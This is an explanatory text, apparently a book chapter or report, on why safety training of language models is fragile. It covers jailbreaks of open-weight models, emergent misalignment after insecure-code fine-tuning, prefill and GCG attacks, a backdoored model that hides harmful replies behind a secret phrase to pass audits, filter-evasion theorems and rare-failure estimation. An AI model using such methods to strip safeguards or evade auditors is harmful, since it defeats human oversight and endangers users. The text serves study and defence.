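FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, refused every harmful request made directly, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. One was a public jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, used unchanged. These attacks used prompts, not training, so the test doesn't measure how easily someone could retrain the model. It does show the risk of releasing weights with a known weakness, because DeepSeek can protect its own service and improve its next model but can't patch copies that others have downloaded.

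Someone who runs a copy of the model can also leave out any filters the developer supplied. The only safeguards that necessarily come with the weights are those trained into them, and further training can remove them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was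 about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

These rates come from eight questions that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. In control experiments, training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. If so, a model trained to slip flaws into an unsuspecting user's code is learning to behave maliciously, and it carries that behaviour over to other subjects.

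The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones, so a test containing only harmful requests could miss the change.

Other researchers have found the effect with different data and larger models. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations led to misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights, and alignment scores fell in all four. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well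 but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

It is less certain how much of this would happen with a real company's data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' argument that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless data. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that most of the datasets are at least partly machine-written. In one study, training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but many of the resulting replies were incoherent. However, even data that looks harmless can have unexpected effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also mentions an experiment in which training on outdated bird names shifted the identity a model adopted.

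This makes fine-tuning less precise than its loss function suggests. Many different changes to the weights would fit the examples, and some affect much more than the task. A broad change in the model's persona is easier to learn than one confined to the task, according to work by Soligo and colleagues summarised in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. If the e-mail company's old replies routinely misled customers about refunds, a model fine-tuned on them might learn to mislead people about other things too.

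Stopping training early is unlikely to solve this. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten training steps and found no simple stopping point at which it had learned the task without also undergoing the wider change.

Further training can reduce the misalignment but may leave some that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard test questions. When the researchers added a system prompt about coding, it again gave misaligned answers to two of them, though rarely. A company that repairs a model this way should therefore also test it with prompts that resemble the original bad data.

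### Why safety training comes off so easily

It is surprising that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's safeguards, because a model has billions of weights and safety seems to depend on a small number of the directions in which they can change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first calculates how much fine-tuning would affect these sensitive directions if it moved the weights in a random direction. With n weights and d sensitive directions, about d/n of the squared length of the change would fall in the sensitive directions. For 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one ten-millionth.

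Real fine-tuning isn't random, and Springer and colleagues argue that it tends to curve towards the sensitive directions. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of alignment is approximately

loss of alignment ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's probabilities, here on prompts where safety matters. If training starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions, those in which a change alters the probabilities most, this loss of alignment is close to zero at first. But the direction of training changes as the weights move. If it turns partly towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows with the square of the training time t. The loss of alignment grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time then makes the loss 16 times as large,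 so safety would seem stable for a while and then appear to collapse.

The proof covers only early training, and assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned and that training turns towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under these conditions. They didn't measure the turn, because that requires too much computation, so their experiments on two small models don't test the fourth-power law. The experiments confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The overlap between those directions and the change in the weights mostly distinguished harmful from harmless data after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a Llama model with LoRA on each of two harmless datasets left its harmfulness score at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that all fine-tuning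 increased harmfulness.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the model's last layers. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see whether it favoured refusal or compliance words. In the safe model, the refusal signal was stronger near the last layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. The model seems to have kept its information about harmful requests but lost the link between that information and refusal. Qi and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that safety training makes only surface-level changes.

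Two further results support this account. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and so few could hardly have taught the model from scratch what is harmful. Starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without any training. The researchers also found that random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen because they pulled against safety training, so a company can't expect to solve the problem by removing a few unusual examples from its data.

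In both papers, safety depends on few directions, but the accounts differ on when the model becomes highly sensitive to changes along them. In Springer and colleagues' theory, this sensitivity is already high after safety training. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then raised it in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in the final one.

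Another explanation is that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity. In its experiments, training a model towards aligned behaviour gave a higher training loss than reversing that training, for every model and dataset. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this tendency to the pre-training text being vastly larger than any set of safety examples, which gives it a much stronger influence on the model.

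Elasticity could explain why refusals disappear, because a base model has never learned to refuse consistently. It explains emergent misalignment less well, because Betley and colleagues also produced that effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose.

### Screening and hardening

A supplier that offers fine-tuning can screen customers' data first. Qi and colleagues tested such screening on their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers, and the screening in its fine-tuning service stopped none of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible in 2023. But none of these tools flagged the ten examples without openly harmful content, which did almost as much damage. A supplier also can't reject ordinary business data just because it might weaken refusals.

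The supplier can instead add safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful and 100 safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to 23 per cent of the test requests, down from 92 per cent without the safety examples. For the public set of ordinary instructions, adding 500 safety examples cut the rate from 32 to 20 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better. In every case the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning.

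Testing the finished model is another option, but an attacker can prepare for the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2 per cent of plain requests, but to 63.3 per cent when a secret phrase followed them. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model. These figures come from one service in 2023, and the researchers told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing. Withdrawing the service is a more thorough remedy, and OpenAI is now doing this for self-serve customers.

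Nobody can screen what people do with weights they have downloaded, so researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove through further training. Qi and colleagues point to early work that prepared smaller models during pre-training to resist harmful fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues tested two milder measures, LoRA and a training method called ASAM, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. Both reduced the early loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but protected less as the amount of data grew. LoRA isn't reliably safer with bad data either. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on risky financial advice, its harmfulness score rose to 4.71 out of 5 with LoRA and to 3.82 with ordinary fine-tuning.

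These measures can help a company that wants to keep its model safe, but an attacker who downloads a copy can train it with another method.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The safeguards discussed so far normally stop a model from using dangerous knowledge that it still has. The developer of an open-weight model can instead remove dangerous material from the text before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into such models.

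A safeguard should be more durable if the model never learned the dangerous information. If a model has learned how to make a dangerous substance but has been trained not to explain it, an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If it never learned the method, it still can't explain it once the refusals are gone. The attacker would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes expertise as well as computing power.

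Suppressing an answer after pre-training, which researchers often call "unlearning", is not equivalent to leaving the data out of training. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of that term, points out that making certain outputs less likely doesn't in general guarantee a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data.

Qi and colleagues warned that strictly filtering pre-training data is expensive and can't completely prevent jailbreaks, because a model may still work out harmful content from what it did learn. A user can also supply the missing facts in the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. And much dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful science, so removing more of it makes the model worse at legitimate work.

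The method is also limited to harms that depend on rare knowledge. It might keep a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, but it can't stop an e-mail assistant from sending out customer data, because that takes no special knowledge.

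## Why can none of the three methods rule a behaviour out?

Prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF all leave an unwanted reply with some probability. That probability depends on the input, so even if it is tiny for familiar inputs, nobody can say in advance how far an unfamiliar one will raise it. In theory, a few sentences of input can undo a large reduction in the probability. Safety training protects against some inputs much better than others, and it often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply. Learned filters stop many of the remaining failures but aren't guaranteed to stop them all.

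### What was possible stays possible

Dutt and colleagues give a short proof that support-preserving training, which changes replies' probabilities without ruling any out, can't eliminate harmful replies. This training multiplies each reply's probability by a positive factor, so the total probability of the harmful replies is still a sum of positive numbers and stays above zero. To remove those replies, a method would have to multiply their probabilities by exactly zero, as a mask does.

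In the e-mail example, RLHF with β at 0.5 left the harmful reply with a probability of 0.78 per cent, or odds of 0.00785. If a stranger writes an e-mail that multiplies those odds by 1,000, they become 7.85, and the probability rises to 89 per cent. With stronger training, at a β of 0.25, the same e-mail would raise the probability only to 13 per cent. If fine-tuning, RLHF and the system prompt together had cut the initial probability to 1 in 190,000, the e-mail would raise it to 0.5 per cent, and an attacker would have to multiply the odds by about 1.5 million to reach 89 per cent.

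The factor of 1,000 is invented, and support preservation is no evidence that such an e-mail exists. Softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, so the proof applies equally to a model that would never misbehave in the lifetime of the universe. Banks rely on encryption even though a random guess at a 128-bit key has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of succeeding. But cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts against the standard ciphers and found none of practical use, whereas people regularly find inputs that make a harmful reply much more likely. The argument against the three methods therefore needs an explanation of how an input can undo training.

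### How many sentences does an attack need?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give such an account, which they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. One can think of the parts as different sources of training text, such as abusive forum posts and courteous letters. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's behaviour is the expected score of the next sentence it writes.

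A prompt changes the weights of the two parts. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds of the badly behaved part are

odds = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A prompt that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋.

The main theorem rests on two assumptions about P₋. Its average score must never rise above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And in text sampled from P₋, each new sentence must favour P₋ over P₊ by at least a fixed amount d on average, however much text has come before. (The paper measures this as a KL divergence and writes β for d.) A prompt of n such sentences then raises the logarithm of the odds by at least d × n on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that, for any small ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences is

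(1/d) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the attack only a little. If training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million, log(1/α) doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. With d at 5, the low end of the paper's estimates, and ε at 0.1, the attack grows only from 2.1 to 3.5 sentences, because each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by about 148.

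A fixed system prompt gives limited protection. Under further assumptions, including that the system prompt is typical of P₊, the length of a successful attack grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. With the values Wolf and colleagues estimated for one model, a ten-sentence system prompt would add about 20 sentences to the attack that the theorem guarantees. The model's refusals help in a similar way. They become part of the conversation and favour P₊, so an attacker who starts with a short request has more text to overcome. Generating 1,000 replies and letting a perfect judge choose the best would add only another 1.4 sentences at the same d.

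### Does the theorem describe real models?

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF model from Meta. Nobody knows how to isolate the part of a model that produces bad behaviour, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an unwanted trait and used the copy's text to prompt the original. Within a few sentences the original began to behave like the copy, roughly as the formula predicted. A standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The traits concerned personality and opinion, such as low agreeableness and hostility to immigration. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon may be harder to overcome with prompts.

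The assumptions are the theorem's weakest point. One can write any distribution as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem also requires P₋ to keep behaving badly after every prompt and to stay easy to tell apart from P₊. It therefore applies only to models with a persistent badly behaved part, and doesn't show that a model that behaves well after every prompt is impossible. If the difference between the parts fades as the text gets longer, the attack may have to be longer than the formula suggests. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, while a useful set of harmful instructions would take many.

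An attacker also has to find the prompt, which the proof samples from P₋, a part of the model that nobody outside can reach. The attacker doesn't need one exceptional text, though, because most long enough samples from P₋ work, given one more assumption about how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence. Text from the copy in the experiment worked even though the copy was only a rough substitute for P₋. The effort of searching still matters, since experts have needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended systems, and a search through known techniques has sometimes found none.

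In the experiments, the estimated d was also five times larger for the RLHF model than for its base model. If RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, the first effect lengthens the prompt an attacker needs and the second shortens it. Suppose RLHF cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million and raises d from 1 to 5. Then log(1/α) divided by d falls from 6.9 sentences to 2.8, so the trained model would be easier to attack. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and evidence from two traits in one family of models can't settle it.

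### Training covers few inputs

A developer cannot train away every weakness one by one, because there are too many possible inputs to train on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible e-mails of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the prompts in any training set. For inputs outside the training set, the developer relies on generalisation, meaning that what the model learned from some inputs carries over to new ones.

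Trained behaviour often carries over to new cases. An assistant that has learned to ask before sending account numbers will probably also ask before sending home addresses. But a model learns languages, codes and writing styles from an enormous amount of pre-training text, and learns to refuse from far fewer examples. It may therefore be able to answer a request in a form that none of the refusal examples resembled. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested this explanation on a single open-weight model, and the results fit it.

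Models that reason before they answer seem to have the same problem. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that existing safety training for these models works poorly on unfamiliar or adversarial requests. They also criticise giving the whole response one safety score, because a model can learn to earn the score without becoming safer. Their method rewards the model separately for assessing the request in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. That should give training a better target, but the model still learns from a finite set of prompts.

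No theory yet predicts how far such training will carry over. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

Removing the randomness from sampling doesn't solve this. At temperature zero each e-mail has a fixed outcome, but nobody knows what it is until the model has processed that e-mail. Engineers can usually reproduce a failure, but an attacker can also reuse a successful e-mail with confidence. Wolf and colleagues note that their attack also works with greedy decoding and top-p sampling, because it moves the whole distribution towards bad behaviour.

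A company whose mail server rejects every send request from an account knows what the server will do with requests that nobody has written yet. The company can't predict a model's responses to new prompts in the same way, even at temperature zero.

### Why the first few words matter so much

Safety training can also leave gaps within a single reply. Qi and others compared trained models with their base models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) and found that the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern called shallow alignment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured the same pattern in a Llama model with 8 billion weights in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025). The model's KL divergence from its base model was about 1.8 at the start of a reply and fell to about 0.5 further on.

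The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so training can make a harmful reply rare by lowering only the first few. Suppose the opening of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.1 per cent and the rest follows it half the time. The model then produces the whole reply 0.05 per cent of the time, but if an attacker supplies the opening, it completes the reply 50 per cent of the time. Researchers call this a prefill attack. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it, and so can users of a hosted model if the service lets them write the start of a reply.

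Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the way language models continue text. Once a reply has begun with "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model will usually complete the refusal, so training on the later words changes the model little. If the model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the token scores. This gradient limits how much a training step can change the probabilities. Reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.0002 lowers the bound from 0.2C to 0.02C. Lyu and colleagues prove that, if training steps are small enough, the model's predictions for the later tokens stay close to the base model's throughout training.

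Real models fit this only loosely. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after its opening words, but only to around 0.5. When ε is 0.5, the bound is C, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient weakens at all. Lyu and colleagues treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea, because a refusal can continue in several equally good ways that share the probability.

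Bach and colleagues instead explain the pattern by token position. An early token influences everything after it, so the weights that produce it receive corrections from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term. Both explanations can be partly right. A simpler factor is that ordinary safety examples refuse from the first word, so they never show a reply that starts badly and recovers.

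### Can training reach further into the reply?

Lyu and colleagues tested training on such recoveries by further training three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the first on ordinary refusals, the second to refuse after the first 50 tokens of a harmful reply, and the third to return to a refusal after harmful text interrupted it. For the third copy, they inserted the harmful text at whichever of 32 random positions made the model most likely to continue it. They then attacked each copy with 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text, placed either at the start of the reply or at a random point inside a refusal.

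| Further training | Harmful text at the start (25 / 100 tokens) | Harmful text inside a refusal (25 / 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery from an interruption | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

The first row shows that a refusal already under way gave almost no protection. Training on harmful openings worked well against short harmful openings, but attacks inside a refusal still succeeded about five times as often as short openings did. Training on interruptions generalised better. It also cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that adds a computed string of text to the prompt, from 34.5 to 2.5 per cent, but a long harmful opening still succeeded about a fifth of the time. The model is small and dates from 2023, so these percentages don't describe current commercial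 systems, but the experiment shows under controlled conditions that the training generalised unevenly.

Others have reported large improvements too. Bach and colleagues ran a Llama model alongside its base model and penalised the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability. In a test with a four-token harmful opening, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and most scores for general ability barely changed. Running two models for every reply takes much more computation, so they then trained a similar effect into the weights, which reduced attack success rates by 48 to 98 per cent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect.

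*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. Training then mainly changes the assessment and the tokens around the decision. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the replies became safer or less safe to match it. An attacker who could edit the model's output could therefore still make its replies less safe by changing only the decision.

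Even if a model is far into a harmful reply and keeps going, its internal activity may still show that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. From the model's internal activity at those markers, a simple classifier could tell harmful text from harmless text, and the difference became clearer as the reply grew longer. Software could use that signal to stop a reply at any point, but it would be a learned filter.

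### What filters can't promise

Support preservation doesn't limit filters, because a filter can block a reply however likely the model is to write it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves other limits on filters. Its main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. Most filters are like this, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the same question of trust.

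The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of hiding a message. Anyone can create the puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long series of calculations that nobody can shorten. The attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. A program that writes innocent prompts normally chooses between words at random, but the attacker uses the puzzle to make those choices, and the resulting prompt looks like any other. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, open it and follow the request. The filter doesn't, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

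A second theorem covers filters that screen outputs, including filters with more computing time than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another of similar speed that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. The construction includes its own definition of harm, and they point out that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. They also show that a filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can fail if there are watermarks that survive the rewriting.

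These results depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts accept but nobody has proved. More seriously, they concern specially constructed models that follow instructions hidden in puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that flaws which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Encoded requests that get past weaker filters are already a milder version of the problem.

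Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no filtering method works for every possible model, which is narrower than their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI systems safe. A particular filter might still protect a particular model, but its developer would need evidence about that combination. The main theorem also does not rule out filters with full access to the model's internal activity.

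### The search for a harm floor

In July 2026, Dutt and colleagues looked for a practical counterpart to these theorems by testing whether stronger filtering would drive harmful output to zero or leave a minimum rate, which they call a harm floor. Their prompts came from cybersecurity scenarios they had written and from a publicly available safety dataset. The most successful filter generated up to 64 replies to each prompt and returned the one with the lowest risk score.

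| Model | Harmful with 1 reply | Harmful with 16 replies | Harmful with 64 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The improvement slowed, but we can't tell from these figures where it would stop. For the largest model, the harmful rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 replies. The paper's mathematics doesn't settle the question either, because it gives a positive minimum for each fixed number of queries to the model, and that minimum can shrink towards zero as the number grows. The minimum also applies only to a filter that has to return one of the model's own replies. A filter that could replace every reply with a standard refusal would reduce the harmful rate to zero, but it would leave every request unanswered.

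The measure of harm is crude. A program labelled outputs by weighing keywords and other signs of compliance, such as exploit terms and step-by-step instructions, against signs of refusal, and no human checked the labels. A legitimate security lesson could count as harmful, and dangerous advice in unusual words could count as safe. The filter in the table also relied on surface features of the text, so its weakness may explain part of the apparent floor. Much of what got through was harmful content in an educational setting, or a partial answer with a disclaimer. A more elaborate filter, which looked for exploit patterns and included a limited self-critique, also left some harmful output. Dutt and colleagues say their rates aren't definitive lower bounds. The study shows that several simple filters left a substantial amount of apparent harm, but not that every practical filter must.

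### When is a small probability enough?

A company may be able to accept ordinary mistakes if they are rare enough. If the assistant receives 1,000 e-mails a day and sends data without approval once in every 190,000, it will make this mistake about twice a year. The company might accept that rate if the data are delivery dates, but not if they are medical records.

But the figure of 1 in 190,000 applies only to e-mails like the one in the example. If each sentence of an attack multiplied the odds by 148, as in Wolf and colleagues' formula with d = 5, three sentences would raise the probability to about 95 per cent. Real attacks may be much less efficient, and developers can make them harder to find. The risk therefore depends heavily on who can choose the input. A program that summarises reports by the company's own staff has few potential attackers, whereas anyone can write to the e-mail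 assistant.

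## What can a measured failure rate guarantee?

A test can show, with a stated confidence, that failures are rarer than some rate on inputs like those tested. If the company's e-mail assistant passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million e-mails. Researchers have ways of estimating much lower rates, and some training methods come with a mathematical proof. But these results hold only for the kinds of input they cover, and an attacker can choose other kinds.

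### What a clean test shows

Suppose the assistant sends customer data without approval in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is about exp(−np), which falls to about 0.05 when np reaches 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, the assistant would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

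The company would need three million tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.47 per cent for 1,000 tests. If the company then fixes that failure, it needs new tests, because it has adapted the assistant to the old ones. The 5 per cent chance of error also applies to each candidate, so a supplier that tested 20 versions, each with a true failure rate just above 0.3 per cent, would expect about one of them to pass 1,000 tests without a failure.

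The tests must also be drawn independently from the e-mails the assistant will receive. Sending the same e-mail 1,000 times at temperature zero amounts to one test. If the testers write 50 versions of each of 20 e-mails, and the wording never affects the result, they have in effect 20 tests and a limit of about 14 per cent.

### How small rates add up

The chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the failure rate per attempt. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. This differs from the average number of failures, which is one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two in a footnote about a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate. Such a model would average one harmful output a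 day but produce none on about 37 per cent of days.

Even rare failures can happen often in the largest services. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, something that happens once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

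The same arithmetic applies to the steps of one task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 50 steps without an error 61 per cent of the time. To do so 95 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

### When attempts and steps aren't independent

Suppose one e-mail in 1,000 always makes the assistant fail and the others never do. Someone who sends 1,000 e-mails picked at random has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one failure. Someone who picks one e-mail at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.1 per cent chance. Real inputs fall between these extremes, which helps explain why a series of a hundred prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than it would have if the attempts were independent. If an attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts have a better chance than the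 first, so the series succeeds more often than independent attempts would.

Errors within a task tend to cluster too. If an agent picks the wrong customer at step 3, many later steps will also be wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of tasks contain no errors and the rest contain five errors in 50 steps. The agent is right at 99 per cent of steps, but it completes 90 per cent of tasks without error, rather than the 61 per cent expected if errors were independent. Pass^k scores show that failures also cluster in particular tasks, since agents succeed at some tasks almost every time and often fail at others.

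Failures can also cluster in time. A faulty update affects every conversation at once, so a company that averages one failure a day might see none for three months and then ninety in a morning.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how often rare failures appear when a model gets the same request repeatedly. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small, safety-trained open-weight models. They first took each model's greedy reply, then sampled 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.

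| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would have rated four of these models as nearly equal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites related work by Hughes and others, in which the share of requests where a jailbreak succeeds rises predictably with the number of attempts.

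An automated judge classified the replies as harmful or harmless, and at this scale even a very accurate judge can give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to 63 per cent of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was much lower than that, at least on that model's replies.

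### Estimating a rare reply with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and still not enough for a failure that happens once in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by steering its internal activity, sample replies from the copy, and correct for the difference. For k replies y₁ to y_k, with h = 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

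estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Here p is the original model's probability for the reply and q is the copy's. If the copy writes a certain harmful reply a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a reply. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

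The method's estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every reply the original can. But if the copy rarely produces some kind of harmful reply, a limited sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Liu and colleagues don't need an unsafe copy. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals. At each pause, they use the model's internal activity to estimate how likely each unfinished reply is to turn harmful, and group the replies accordingly. Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look suspicious. They continue 50 copies drawn from the suspicious pair and 50 from the other 98. The suspicious pair had a total weight of 0.02, so each of its 50 copies gets 0.0004. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful replies to estimate how often the model's replies are harmful. Because each group keeps its total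 weight, the estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor, but poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise.

Both methods estimate the risk of one fixed prompt, but Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating how often a rare input occurs

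Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the sampling temperature to zero and varied the input instead, to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token. Their models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs were artificial, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true rates, and chose tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

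One group of methods used importance sampling: they searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the search. The other group used activation extrapolation. Its main method recorded the model's internal states on ordinary inputs instead of searching, and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these artificial states that would produce the token. This calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

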